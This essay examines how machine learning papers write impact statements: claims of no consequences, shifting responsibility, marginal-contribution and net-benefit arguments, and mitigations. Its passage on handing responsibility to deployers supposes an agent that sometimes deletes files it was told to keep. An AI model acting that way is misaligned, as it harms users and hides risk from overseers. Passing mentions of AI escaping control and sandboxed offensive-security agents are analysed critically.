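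She proposed that authors discuss impact in the related-work section and cite critical scholarship there instead of relying on their own impressions. Machine learning researchers have little training in social questions and little incentive to criticize their own work, while the scholars they would cite have more training and more incentive to be critical. Authors already know that reviewers may mark them down for missing a relevant paper. They also often write this section early, when they might still change the project, although Hullman doubted that many would.

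Her proposal would make the no-consequences claim easier to check. A reader can't check "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted", since it reports a feeling. If a paper on a new image generator cites nothing on deepfakes, a reviewer can name the papers it left out.

One commenter replied that authors would copy citations as readily as they copy sentences. Everyone would cite the same few critical papers, however bad or outdated, and truly new work would have no critics to cite. The commenter preferred an experiment in which a conference excuses a random half of its papers from the statement and checks a year later whether their effects were any worse. Hullman answered that researchers could presumably still choose not to address impact in low-risk papers. The worry about copied citations is plausible, but a bad citation at least gives a reviewer something to dispute. The experiment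 would be hard to carry out because a single paper's effect on society is difficult to measure, even after many years.

There appears to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the ready-made sentence. A count would be fairly easy to produce, since a text search of the proceedings would find every exact copy, and only the edited versions would need a human reader. The count would show how often authors decline to discuss consequences, but not how often they are right to do so.

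### What ICML excuses in general-purpose methods

In 2024, ICML's *Publication Ethics* required authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks associated with their methods, and it made no exception for general methods. If there were risks, authors had to explain their decisions and discuss potential mitigations.

ICML loosened the rule in 2025. The rule now covered risks "directly associated" with the work, and ICML "strongly encouraged" authors to propose mitigations when feasible. ICML added that some risks may lie beyond the "reasonable scope of the research", particularly those that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", and that authors don't have to cover these comprehensively. ICML kept this wording for 2026.

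ICML's allowance is narrower than the claim that a general method has no consequences to discuss. It covers speculative and unforeseeable applications, so a risk that authors can readily foresee doesn't qualify just because their method is general. It also excuses authors only from comprehensive treatment, so they can still be expected to write a sentence or two. ICML still expects authors to acknowledge bias in a hiring algorithm and to discuss the risks of a weapons application.

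ICML's examples are all applications. ICML gives no example of a risk that researchers must discuss when they present a general method, and it doesn't say how likely a harm must be before it stops being speculative. A foreseeable harm can also be called speculative. Many people have foreseen that AI systems could escape human control, but an author can still call that outcome speculative because it hasn't happened. An author who wants to omit the subject can probably do so within the rule.

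### Three papers that could make the claim

The theory claim and the generality claim rest on the same argument:

1. The authors can't name a particular use for their result.
2. People who can't name a particular use can't foresee any consequences.
3. Authors need to discuss only the consequences that they can foresee.

It follows that the authors have nothing to discuss. The last premise is reasonable if the authors have made some effort to look ahead. The other two are true of only some papers.

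The claim that a paper has no consequences to discuss can be correct. One example is a convergence proof, which shows that a training procedure eventually settles on a solution, for a procedure that engineers have used for years and know from experience works. The proof doesn't let anyone train a model they couldn't train before, and it doesn't lower anyone's costs. The authors could truthfully say so in one line, and a paragraph about deepfakes would add nothing useful.

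If it follows from the same proof that engineers can safely take larger steps during training and finish in two thirds of the time, the paper contains a faster optimizer as well as theorems. Whether a paper is theory therefore matters less than whether its readers can use it to do something new, or to do something familiar with fewer resources.

Researchers who develop an optimizer can truthfully say that they have no particular use in mind. The second premise still fails, because they can foresee a consequence without naming a use. They have measured that training costs less, and this holds whether a company makes tumor detectors or surveillance software. Having reported the saving in their abstract, they are poorly placed to call its effects unforeseeable.

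Authors who make this claim about an optimizer could reply that every optimizer paper has the same consequences, so repeating them tells readers nothing. That is a fair reason to leave out a paragraph of generalities, but a weaker reason to leave out the size of the effect, which differs from paper to paper and which the authors know best. They could also reply that their optimizer saves too little to matter, but then they are making the marginal-contribution argument, conceding that there is a consequence and disputing its size.

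The claim is weakest for general training methods, because a method with many uses usually has more consequences. Suppose a team uses trial and error to teach language models to carry out long tasks on a computer, and tests them on repairing software and using websites. The team can't list everything that people will do with such models, but its own tests show two uses that the paper could discuss.

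OpenAI's GPT-3 paper presented a language model that could do many different tasks, about as general a result as any at NeurIPS 2020. Its generality didn't prevent its authors from discussing consequences. They wrote the longest impact statement of the conference, which covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of them had worked mainly on this analysis, and most papers have no such help. A doctoral student with a new training method can't be expected to match that statement, but could write a paragraph on the uses that the experiments already cover.

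Kou and colleagues go further and argue that even the most basic machine learning research is never neutral about its applications, because researchers have to respond to their funders. They cite an analysis of US Department of Defense grant solicitations, which found that the label "basic research" often obscured military aims. This shows that a funder may have a use in mind, but not that the author of a given theorem knows of that use or that the theorem advances it. It therefore doesn't refute the claim that the convergence proof has no consequences to discuss.

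Kou and colleagues are more persuasive on authors who postpone the question. They borrow the term "generality debt" from other researchers to describe relying on a tool's flexibility to put off hard engineering, scientific or social decisions. Someone else then has to make those decisions, often with less knowledge of the method. Kou and colleagues also answer the complaint that nobody can trace a path from a general result to a specific harm, replying that something unknown may still be knowable. That is true, but it supports studying such paths more than it supports requiring every author to describe one.

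Kou and colleagues write mainly about the benefits that researchers promise, which suggests a simple check on the no-consequences claim. A paper can't consistently state in its introduction that a general method will help doctors and make cars safer, then state at the end that the method has no foreseeable application. According to Kou and colleagues, deleting the promises wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because reviewers and funders would still assume that the work is useful.

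The ready-made sentence needs a different test, because authors who use it admit that their work has consequences. ICML's condition is that these are already well established. That is a good reason not to explain them again, but it doesn't answer a safety objection, because a well-known harm can still be serious. Someone who objects that faster progress leaves too little time for testing is objecting to the paper's stated goal, "to advance the field". The sentence is adequate for the convergence proof and for small improvements to harmless tools, but for a large gain in general capability, it leaves out the authors' reason for going ahead.

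### What a specific statement contains

Authors can also fill a paragraph without saying anything about their own paper. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish such boilerplate from useful statements in 25 prominent papers on music generation. Most of these papers introduced new systems, so they are closer to a sample of capabilities research than the NeurIPS statements are, though they cover only one application. The team took 16 papers from an existing list and chose the other nine because it considered them influential or technically leading, so the percentages may not hold for music papers in general.

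Thirteen of the 25 papers contained some form of ethics statement, with a median length of 147 words. Two of these only briefly mentioned that their training data was biased, without saying how or what would follow from the bias. The other twelve papers had no statement, which isn't quite the same as claiming that there was nothing to discuss, since their authors may never have faced the question.

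Thickstun and colleagues, whose 1,576-word statement was by far the longest, dealt with the same subject specifically. They explained that their training data was mostly Western music, so their model would tend to complete a piece according to "Western rules of composition". A musician from another tradition can tell from this what will go wrong and why. By contrast, "our data may contain biases" would fit almost any machine learning paper.

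They were equally direct about copying. They cited evidence that text and image models memorize their training data, and wrote that they were certain music models were "similarly capable of plagiarism". Only one other paper of the 25 discussed copyright infringement, although 20 had at least one author from industry. The team behind Moûsai, a music generator, collected roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was exempt from copyright infringement. That statement is also specific, but it covers only whether the team was allowed to use the songs, not how the model might affect the people who recorded them.

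Barnett and colleagues compared these papers with those from two music conferences. At ISMIR 2024, where authors could add an extra page on ethics, 37 of 133 papers had a statement, and the team judged that 29 of these discussed possible ethical implications. Six of the other eight reported only that an ethics board had approved the project. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Few went beyond topics like funding and the recruitment of participants. NIME asks authors for funding sources, conflicts of interest and consent, and its instructions hardly mention the effects of the work, so this isn't entirely the authors' fault.

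A harm that applies to many papers can still be worth stating. Seven of the thirteen statements discussed the effect on musicians' jobs and income, and Barnett and colleagues think all 25 papers could have. An author can make this point specific by naming the kind of musicians the system could replace, such as those who write background music for advertisements.

None of the 25 papers mentioned the environment, even though their authors would have had the numbers needed to estimate energy use. Barnett and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of processors by the power each draws and the hours of training. For example, 64 processors that each draw 700 watts for 100 hours use 4,480 kilowatt-hours. Researchers can do this calculation for their own experiments without predicting any application, however general their training method is.

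## The claim that responsibility lies with someone else

Unlike the energy used in training, most harms depend on what other people do with a result. Many authors therefore accept that their paper could lead to harm, but place the responsibility on someone else, such as a criminal, a customer or a future researcher.

Responsibility can mean blame for a harm that has happened or the job of preventing one. If a forger uses a published image generator to fake a photograph of a politician, most of the blame belongs to the forger, but someone else has to do the job of prevention. Papers that place responsibility elsewhere usually make a stronger case about who is to blame than about who will prevent the harm.

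### How Liu and colleagues studied the statements

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied papers from NeurIPS 2021, when impact statements were voluntary. They wrote software that searched the papers and their PDF appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and copied the text from the first match to the next section heading. It found statements in 768 papers, about a third of the total.

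To see what the software had missed, the team read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of societal impact. This is a weak check, because even if one in ten of those papers discussed it, a random dozen would include none of them about 28 percent of the time.

The team split up 340 statements to read, then met to agree on themes. They then classified a random sample of 231 statements by agency and responsibility. Agency is whether authors seem to believe they have control over identifying or reducing harms. Responsibility is whether they appear to take ownership of those tasks. Both classifications require judging what a short text implies. Authors who write that a use is "beyond our control" may lack control, not want it, or have given the matter little thought.

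The sample isn't limited to capabilities research. Because only about a third of the papers had a statement, an argument found in 14 percent of statements appears in about 5 percent of all papers. A statement can contain several arguments, so the percentages can't be added together.

### Harm from users, data and settings

In 33 of the 231 statements (14 percent), authors wrote that malicious users could use their work to cause harm. One team wrote that its method for finding flaws in neural networks could make the networks more robust, but that the flaws "can be exploited by an adversary". Deepfakes, fake news and surveillance came up most often, although one statement mentioned biochemical weapons.

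Liu and colleagues read these passages as implying that some harm is inevitable once a user has bad intentions. How much harm such a user can do also depends on what the authors release, so authors who mention the user but not this choice leave out a factor they control. A forger with only the paper may need months and an expert to rebuild the system, while one with the trained model can start the same day.

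Other authors attribute possible harm to biased data or a biased model that someone else supplies. For example, one statement includes the warning that "such learning is only as good as the data used for training". The study reports the count as "14%, N=23", but 23 of 231 statements is 10 percent, and 14 percent would be 32. The digits of the count may have been swapped, so the true share is probably either 10 or 14 percent. The argument is reasonable when authors publish only a method and other people choose the data, but it fails when they release a model trained on data they chose themselves.

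Another 41 statements (18 percent) discussed use outside the intended setting. Some of these warnings are useful. One team warned that its method for removing noise from images assumes the noise follows a certain family of statistical distributions, and may not work on real images where it doesn't. A hospital can test its own scans for this. Another team, which developed a method for representing videos, wrote that people could use it for "a variety of purposes beyond our control", which gives users nothing to test or avoid.

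Only 18 statements (7.8 percent) claimed that theoretical work has no impact on society. Authors who chose to write about harm in 2021 thus attributed it to users, data or settings more often than they denied it on the grounds that their work was theoretical.

### Leaving the job to practitioners, the subfield or future work

Authors also name people who should deal with the harm. Liu and colleagues describe three versions of the claim that someone else is responsible, but don't count how often each appears. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 72 of 300 statements from 2020 (24 percent) indicated who should act. Some of those authors named themselves, so 72 is not a count of authors who assigned responsibility to others. Another 22 statements (7.3 percent) recommended action without indicating who should take it.

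In the first version of this claim, papers assign responsibility to practitioners, the people who apply a method to a real problem. One team wrote that "practitioners need to pay sufficient attention to various perspectives on their problems". Authors often ask practitioners for "care" or "caution" but offer little further guidance, so an engineer at a bank, for example, still doesn't know which mistake to look for.

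Authors who use the subfield argument say that their paper has the same problems as every other paper on the subject. A team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that clustering methods in general raise fairness and privacy issues, but said its own research was "not expected to introduce new negative societal impact beyond what is already known". Some of the conference's ethics reviewers accepted similar reasoning.

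A subfield can act only through its members. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility of its own, separate from that of each person in it. Researchers who study clustering are more organized than a random crowd, since they read one another's papers and meet at workshops, but they have no officers who could adopt a privacy fix on everyone's behalf. If somebody has already solved the shared problem, a team can cite the solution. Otherwise, a team that leaves the problem to the subfield is relying on other researchers, who can also leave it to someone else.

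Authors who make the future-work argument expect later research to find the remedy. A team that studied meta-learning, in which a model learns how to pick up new tasks from few examples, wrote that "further study of uncertainty quantification in meta-learning approaches will be essential" to minimize harm in real applications. That may well be correct, and no team can solve every problem in one paper, but the method becomes available on publication whether or not anyone does the further study. The argument is more convincing if the authors have begun the study themselves or hold back the trained model until somebody finishes it.

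Liu and colleagues worry that an author who writes an impact statement describing one harm after another as outside researchers' control may become more convinced that researchers have no part in preventing harm. This is plausible, but they looked only at finished statements, so they couldn't test whether writing them changed anyone's mind.

### The marginal-contribution argument

The clustering team's claim that its work adds nothing new is a case of the marginal-contribution argument, that a paper adds too little to what is already possible to cause any additional harm worth discussing. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a clear example from NeurIPS 2020, in which Biggs and colleagues described their method as an improvement that "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning" and concluded that it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology "already available to anyone".

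The argument has three steps:

1. People can already do almost everything that the paper lets them do.
2. The paper therefore adds almost no harm.
3. Authors need to discuss only the harm that their paper adds.

The first step in this argument is often true, and readers can check it by comparing the paper's results with earlier ones. This makes the argument better than an unsupported assurance that the work is safe.

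The second step doesn't always follow, because a small improvement can have a large effect near a threshold. Suppose a fraudulent phone call with a cloned voice costs $1.05 to make and brings in $1.04 on average, so nobody makes such calls for profit. A 2 percent cut lowers the cost to just under $1.03, and the calls become profitable. Authors rarely know where the thresholds are. If one of 200 similar papers will cross a threshold and nobody can tell which, each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing all of the harm. Whether authors can ignore that chance depends on how bad the harm would be.

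The third step is a problem even without a threshold. Suppose 200 papers each cut the cost of training a model by 2 percent. Together they reduce it to 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent, of the original, so a training run that cost $1 million would now cost about $17,600. With one paper fewer, it would cost about $17,900. Each team could truthfully call its own effect small, but someone who read all 200 impact statements would not learn that training had become 57 times cheaper.

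The later papers also contribute more than "2 percent" suggests. A laboratory with a fixed budget of $1 million can do 57 times as much training after the last paper as before the first. The last paper alone adds more training than the budget bought at the start.

This doesn't make each team responsible for the whole fall in cost. A team could fairly say that its share is 2 percent and that many such papers together have a large effect. But it should also scale down the benefits it claims by the same proportion. A saving too small to help a criminal is probably too small to help a hospital, unless the team can explain why the hospital would gain more.

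### How small gains combine in practice

The example assumes that separate savings multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on small language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in training efficiency, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. If the savings in the 200 papers overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, the total saving would still be very large, at about 93 percent instead of 98, even though no single paper had an important effect.

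Real gains are also much less equal than those in the example. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, counting every doubling equally, to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The smaller improvements together made training only about 2.6 times more efficient. Many efficiency researchers could therefore have made the marginal-contribution argument honestly, but the inventors of the transformer could not.

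They might not have known when they published that an efficiency gain can grow with scale. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. For the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient. That estimate could be well off, because it extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* treats the general finding, that progress has mostly favored large training runs, as conclusively shown. A team that measures a small gain on a small model has therefore shown only that the gain is small at that size.

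### Whether someone else would have published it

The best defense of the marginal-contribution argument is that if another team would soon publish the same method, withholding the paper only delays the harm by a few weeks or months, and the authors lose the credit for little benefit. This defense can apply even to a major discovery.

Authors who say others would soon have found the same method are making a prediction. It is more plausible if other teams posted nearly the same method at about the same time, if experts who haven't seen the paper expect the result within a year, or if a capable team given only the earlier literature finds the method quickly. It would count against the prediction if all the ingredients had been public for years and nobody had combined them, or if the work needed data that only one company has. Authors who call their method surprising in the introduction also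 weaken their case.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much innovations helped, so their results can't show how soon another team would have found them. Even if another team did find them, it might not publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* notes that a leading company may keep its innovations from spreading to the rest of the industry. If such a company already uses a method in secret, a paper on it greatly increases what everyone else can do, with little effect on the company's own abilities.

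The length of the delay matters too. A three-month delay does little good if nobody uses the time, but it may be long enough for a team to build a detector for a new kind of fake voice.

### The problem of many hands

Even if the prediction is right, the authors may still be responsible. Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible when many contribute to a government's decisions. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the excuse clears the person who did it, it would also clear anyone else who might have done it instead, so nobody could be held responsible no matter who acted.

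Thompson avoids this result by changing the test for a cause, so that an act counts if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. When two teams publish the same dangerous method in the same week, each paper counts as a cause of what follows, although neither team could have prevented it alone. On this view, the prediction that others would publish is relevant to how much good withholding the paper would do, but it doesn't excuse the authors from explaining why they published.

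The 200 papers raise a different difficulty, because no single paper is enough to cause the large fall in cost. *Being implicated* discusses a similar case in which three passersby, unaware of one another, ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam. Any two of them could have lifted it, but one alone could not. It seems fair to be indignant with each of them over his death, even though no one person's indifference explains it. The comparison with research is imperfect, because the passersby had no good reason to walk on, whereas research usually has benefits. But the case shows that "my part made no difference" can be true without being a full excuse.

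Software makes it harder to identify who is responsible. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply to machine learning an account of "many hands" that Helen Nissenbaum, one of the team, published in 1996. One group may define the task, another collect the data, a third train the model and a fourth monitor it in use. Many systems also contain a ready-made model built by many people. If the system discriminates against some loan applicants, the fault could lie at any stage or in several combined. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harm as a technical problem that people can address.

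Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often acknowledged harms but considered addressing them someone else's job. One researcher who had developed a general way to optimize models saw no potential for abuse beyond what any machine learning algorithm already allowed. Widder and Nafus object that this ignores how the method helps people with harmful aims pursue them more efficiently. Another participant compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

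An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation didn't take full responsibility for the software framework because others had built it, and he thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Similarly, the technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defense customers was glad that program managers dealt with users, and thought engineers should stay out of those conversations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

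*Engineering Privacy by Design (2020)* reports that one engineer said somebody else would have built the system and another called their own part "a really small one". The interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but 63 percent of the engineers in the paper's survey felt responsible for building in privacy.

### When authors can hand the job on

Sometimes the deployer, the person or organization that puts a system to use, is better placed to prevent harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By these standards, researchers who develop a method for reading X-rays can't be expected to know how every hospital takes its images. One student whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was building software to detect cancer and didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like.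 A hospital's radiologists know how its images are taken, and they can test the software on their own patients' scans before relying on it.

The authors still have work to do before they hand responsibility to someone else. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the duty of a component's makers to state the limits of its proper use from the duty of its users to check that it suits their purpose. The radiologists can do their part only if the paper reports which machines produced the training images and where the method failed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why deployers may not know about a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, they may be unaware of the risk they created, or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together.

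Researchers who develop a general training method often know more than the deployer about its most important risks. Suppose a new method produces agents that complete more tasks but sometimes delete files they were told to keep, and the researchers see this in their tests. A shop that later rents one of these agents sees only the finished product. If the researchers leave the problem to "practitioners" without reporting the deletions, the shop won't know there is a problem to address.

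Authors can also have more control than they admit. One company that Widder and Nafus describe offered its machine learning software both as an open download and through a form that asked for an email address. A participant preferred the form because it let the company see who its users were. Other companies canceled contracts over ethical concerns. A university team has fewer ways to influence its users, and a method fully described in a public paper is almost impossible to take back. But the team can still decide whether to release a trained model, and to whom.

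Assigning responsibility to later users doesn't work when none of them can prevent the harm. A malicious user won't take the care that authors recommend. If publication leads rival companies to shorten their safety tests, a careful deployer can't help much either, because it has no say in how those companies test their models.

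## Admitting a risk and then softening or outweighing it

Some authors admit that their work could do harm, publish it anyway, and defend that choice in one of three ways. They can list benefits alongside the risk. For example, a paper on a voice generator might mention fraud and then patients who have lost their speech. They can also claim that the benefits outweigh the risk, which is the net-benefit argument. Or they can point to a mitigation, a step that reduces the harm, such as a hidden signal that identifies the speech as artificial.

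Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 231 voluntary impact statements from NeurIPS 2021. The sample was not limited to capabilities papers. Authors discussed positive impacts in 84 statements (36 percent) and claimed a net benefit in two (1 percent). Authors proposed a mitigation in 26 statements (11 percent) and reported carrying out a mitigation in five (2.2 percent).

### Setting benefits beside the risk

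In 2021 NeurIPS told authors to focus on negative impacts, so any benefits described in those 84 statements were volunteered. Most of the statements described benefits alongside harms, and some described only benefits. Liu and colleagues regard this as a way of playing down harm. That is a little harsh on the researchers who mentioned both, since NeurIPS had required both a year earlier, and nobody can judge whether research is worth doing from its harms alone.

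A list of benefits doesn't answer a safety objection unless the benefits reduce the harm in question. A voice generator that helps patients can also help criminals, and the patients' gain does nothing for a pensioner who loses her savings to a fake phone call. But if researchers publish a flaw in a bank's voice check and the bank can then fix it, that benefit addresses the objection.

Authors also list benefits when reviewers press them about harm. Of the 56 NeurIPS ethics reviews that authors answered, 15 (27 percent) received a reply describing positive consequences. One team built software that generates speech from silent video of a person's lips, and an ethics reviewer raised the danger of surveillance. In a reply to another reviewer, the team listed uses such as video calls in noisy places, long-distance conversation, and conversation with people who can't produce a voice. Helping people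 who can't speak is a serious benefit. But listing long-distance conversation comes close to restating the risk, because software that can follow speech from far away would also help an eavesdropper.

The NeurIPS checklist requires authors to say whether they discuss both the positive and negative impacts of their work. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), which is about making reasoning models cheaper to run, answers "no" and explains that it mentions lower costs, smaller memory requirements and wider access, but no negative consequences. Its checklist also contains a sentence encouraging "authors" to add a section on "this dual-use concern", which looks like someone's advice, pasted in but not followed.

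*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) answers "yes". It justifies this by citing the positive impact the work could have on scientific discovery and adds, "We have also talked about limitations." A limitation isn't necessarily a harm, so this explanation doesn't support the "yes". Anyone who counted only the answers would rate the less accurate checklist higher.

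### What a net-benefit argument has to establish

In one of the two net-benefit statements, the authors advise "extra caution" to keep their methods away from malicious applications, but believe that "these AI advances will do more good than harm". This is a claim about AI advances, and it could be true even if their own paper did more harm than good. A complete argument for publishing a particular paper needs four premises:

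1. Publishing the work will bring a benefit of a certain size.
2. The harm it can be expected to cause is smaller.
3. No safer course would secure most of the same benefit.
4. The authors are entitled to make this choice for the people who would bear the harm.

Authors nearly always mention the benefit of their work but seldom estimate its size. The relevant benefit is what the paper adds to existing methods, which depends on whether anyone adopts the work. Authors often assume that hospitals will adopt it but treat adoption by criminals as speculation. Hospitals have to test and buy a new system before it helps a patient, while a criminal can start using it as soon as it works.

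The size of the risk is harder to estimate, especially when the harm is unlikely but very large. Suppose a paper will bring $5 million in benefits but could contribute to an accident that costs $1 billion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 million, which is less than the benefits. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 million, which is twice the benefits. Few authors could say which probability is closer to the truth, so a confident claim of net benefit requires either a good estimate of the risk or benefits large enough to outweigh the expected harm even if the estimate is too low.

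Even if a paper correctly estimates that full release would do more good than harm, a more limited release might be better. Suppose that releasing a voice generator to the public would be worth $10 million to patients and would cost fraud victims $6 million, for a net benefit of $4 million. Releasing it only to speech clinics would keep $9 million of the benefit and cut the harm to $1 million, for a net benefit of $8 million. Other safer options include waiting until a detector is ready or publishing the results without the trained model.

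The last premise is about fairness and authority. The authors gain a publication and the patients gain a voice, but the fraud victims only lose, and nobody asked them. A researcher who wanted to run an experiment on those people would need their consent, however large the benefit to others. Authors can reply that they know the work better than anyone else, and that nobody could ask everyone it might affect. This defense is reasonable when the possible harm is small or reversible, or when the people at risk also stand to gain.

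The case for publishing despite an admitted risk is weaker when a mistake can't be undone. If ten teams have found the same dangerous method and nine decide against publishing, the most optimistic team makes the decision for everyone. A team in that position has reason to consult people outside the project and to take seriously the other teams' decisions not to publish.

Liu and colleagues criticize authors who claim a net benefit without thoroughly weighing benefits against harms, and authors who list harms and leave the weighing to readers. They point out that mentioning chemical weapons without explaining why the benefits outweigh that danger gives readers a reason to doubt the value of the work. Researchers who develop a general training method may not be able to make the less subjective calculation that Liu and colleagues call for, because nobody can list all the method's uses.

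Authors usually don't address whether a safer course was available or whether they had the standing to decide. They could address both without forecasting anything, because they know whether they considered a restricted release, why they rejected it, and whether they consulted anyone who might be harmed.

### Mitigation on paper and in practice

A mitigation removes part of a harm, so authors still need a reason to accept the rest. If a watermark stops half of the fraud committed with a voice generator, they need to argue that the generator's benefits outweigh the other half. Authors who end their statement with a mitigation often skip this step, leaving readers to assume that the problem has gone away.

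At least 200 of the 231 statements that Liu and colleagues coded contain no mitigation, either proposed or carried out. In some of those, the authors had named no harm to mitigate, but in many others they had.

Some of the proposals are much easier to act on than others. A team that trained a model on chest X-rays from several hospitals acknowledged that an attacker might recover private patient data. It listed settings that lower the risk, such as a deeper network, which a hospital engineer could use. Another team feared that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed ensuring that the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts", but didn't say who would ensure this or how.

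One of the five completed mitigations concerns the energy needed to train transformers. The paper presents an approximation, whose computation grows only in proportion to the size of the input, as a remedy for the environmental harm. The approximation saves energy each time someone uses it, but it also makes the method attractive to more people. If each training run uses a quarter of the energy but people carry out five times as many, total energy use rises by 25 percent.

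ACL Rolling Review and NeurIPS both give better efficiency and accessibility as examples of mitigation. ACL Rolling Review also suggests that authors cite earlier work on mitigation, and says they can respond to a risk by proposing future research. The mitigation measures in the NeurIPS code of ethics include controlled access to high-risk models, licenses that state the intended use, access to code and model weights for outside scrutiny, and enough information for others to reproduce the results.

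There are good reasons for both openness and control, and a careful team can combine them by giving auditors access that it denies to the public. But a team that releases everything and a team that releases almost nothing can each call its policy a mitigation. Readers therefore learn little from a named mitigation unless the paper also states which harm it reduces and by roughly how much.

### Recognizing misuse without countering it

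The risk of misuse is unusually plain in research on AI agents for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. A better agent helps the specialists but could also help criminals. For *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe (2025) worked with Jürgen Cito to examine papers on 15 such prototypes. Thirteen of the papers mentioned ethical considerations. The most common justification, given in 60 percent of all the papers, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI.

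A 2026 revision, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, extends the work to 54 papers. Happe coded whether each paper recognized dual use, meaning that the same work can serve good and harmful ends, and whether it reported countermeasures against abuse. Two AI models applied the codebook as a check, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement. Fifty-seven percent of the papers recognized dual use, and 15 percent reported a concrete countermeasure, or about a third if general advice to defenders is included. Of the 31 papers that recognized dual use, 15 reported no countermeasure of any kind.

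By contrast, 91 percent described safeguards for the test environment in which the agents ran. These safeguards are useful because an agent that escaped could damage other people's computers, but they do nothing about a stranger who later downloads the agent and deliberately uses it to cause harm.

Happe also provides the best available count of how often authors complete a net-benefit argument. Authors stated both harms and benefits in 44 percent of the papers, but weighed them and recorded an explicit decision in only 7 percent. These capabilities papers cover an openly dangerous subject, so their authors have more reason to weigh harms than almost anyone else in the field. Where the dangers are less obvious, authors probably weigh harms and benefits even less often, although nobody has counted.

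The coding covers only what authors reported, and they may have done more. Half of the papers withheld their code and prompts, but only 7 percent of all papers gave security as the reason. Happe also tried the most generous reading, counting every withheld prototype and all general advice as a countermeasure, and every protected laboratory as a sign that the authors recognized dual use. On that reading, 70 percent of papers had countermeasures and 96 percent recognized dual use. The gap is much smaller, but this reading assumes motives that authors never stated.

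An example from the earlier set of papers shows why the missing reasons matter. One team reported in its results that its system had fully succeeded in 5 of 10 test environments, some of them modeled on real incidents. In the ethics section, the same team wrote that the system's limited capabilities restricted the harm it could cause in practice. Both statements may be accurate, but they give readers different impressions of how dangerous the system is.

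Authors also reached opposite decisions about release. One group withheld the details of its work because "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits", while another released its code so that others could check and build on it. The two systems may have differed enough to justify both choices, but readers can't tell without each team's estimate of the harm. Happe, who has published several prototypes of this kind, tends to favor release.

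### What comes before and after an admission

Authors can also soften an admission with the text around it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from limitations sections in language-processing papers. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 16,067 of these sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025.

One AI model split each section into short passages, and another labeled the passages using a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. The labeling model could also suggest new categories. An AI model then grouped the suggestions and recommended adding each one, merging it with an existing category, or rejecting it, and the researchers made the final decision. After four rounds, the codebook had 40 kinds of limitation and 10 kinds of other material, such as future work, justifications and strong results.

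To test the labels, the researchers coded 150 sections by hand and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.644 among the human coders and 0.647 with the AI added as another coder, so the AI's labels differed from the human labels about as much as those differed from one another. Human agreement was high for future work (0.82) but much lower for justifications (0.50), strong results (0.51) and completed mitigations (0.42), so the figures for those three are less certain.

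The researchers then looked at which material came directly before or after a limitation. Common categories will often appear there by chance, so they used a permutation test as a baseline. They shuffled the order of the labels within each paper 2,000 times, keeping the number of each label the same, and calculated how often each category would appear next to a limitation if order didn't matter. The table gives each category's share of the non-limitation passages next to a limitation.

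| Category and position | Observed | Expected from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Future work, directly after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Justification, directly after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Completed mitigation, directly after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results, directly before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

Thaeprasit and colleagues call the habit of following a limitation with future work or a justification a "soft landing". An author might admit to testing only small models and then promise to test larger ones, or explain that the laboratory couldn't afford them. The researchers call strong results before a limitation a "preemptive buffer". This buffer was most common when the limitation was that a method performed worse than its competitors or a target. Strong results came directly before those limitations 23.3 percent of the time, compared with an expected 9.1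 percent.

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with so many passages even a small difference would be. The excess for justifications is under three percentage points. Most cases of future work following a limitation would remain after shuffling, because three quarters of the sections mention future work somewhere.

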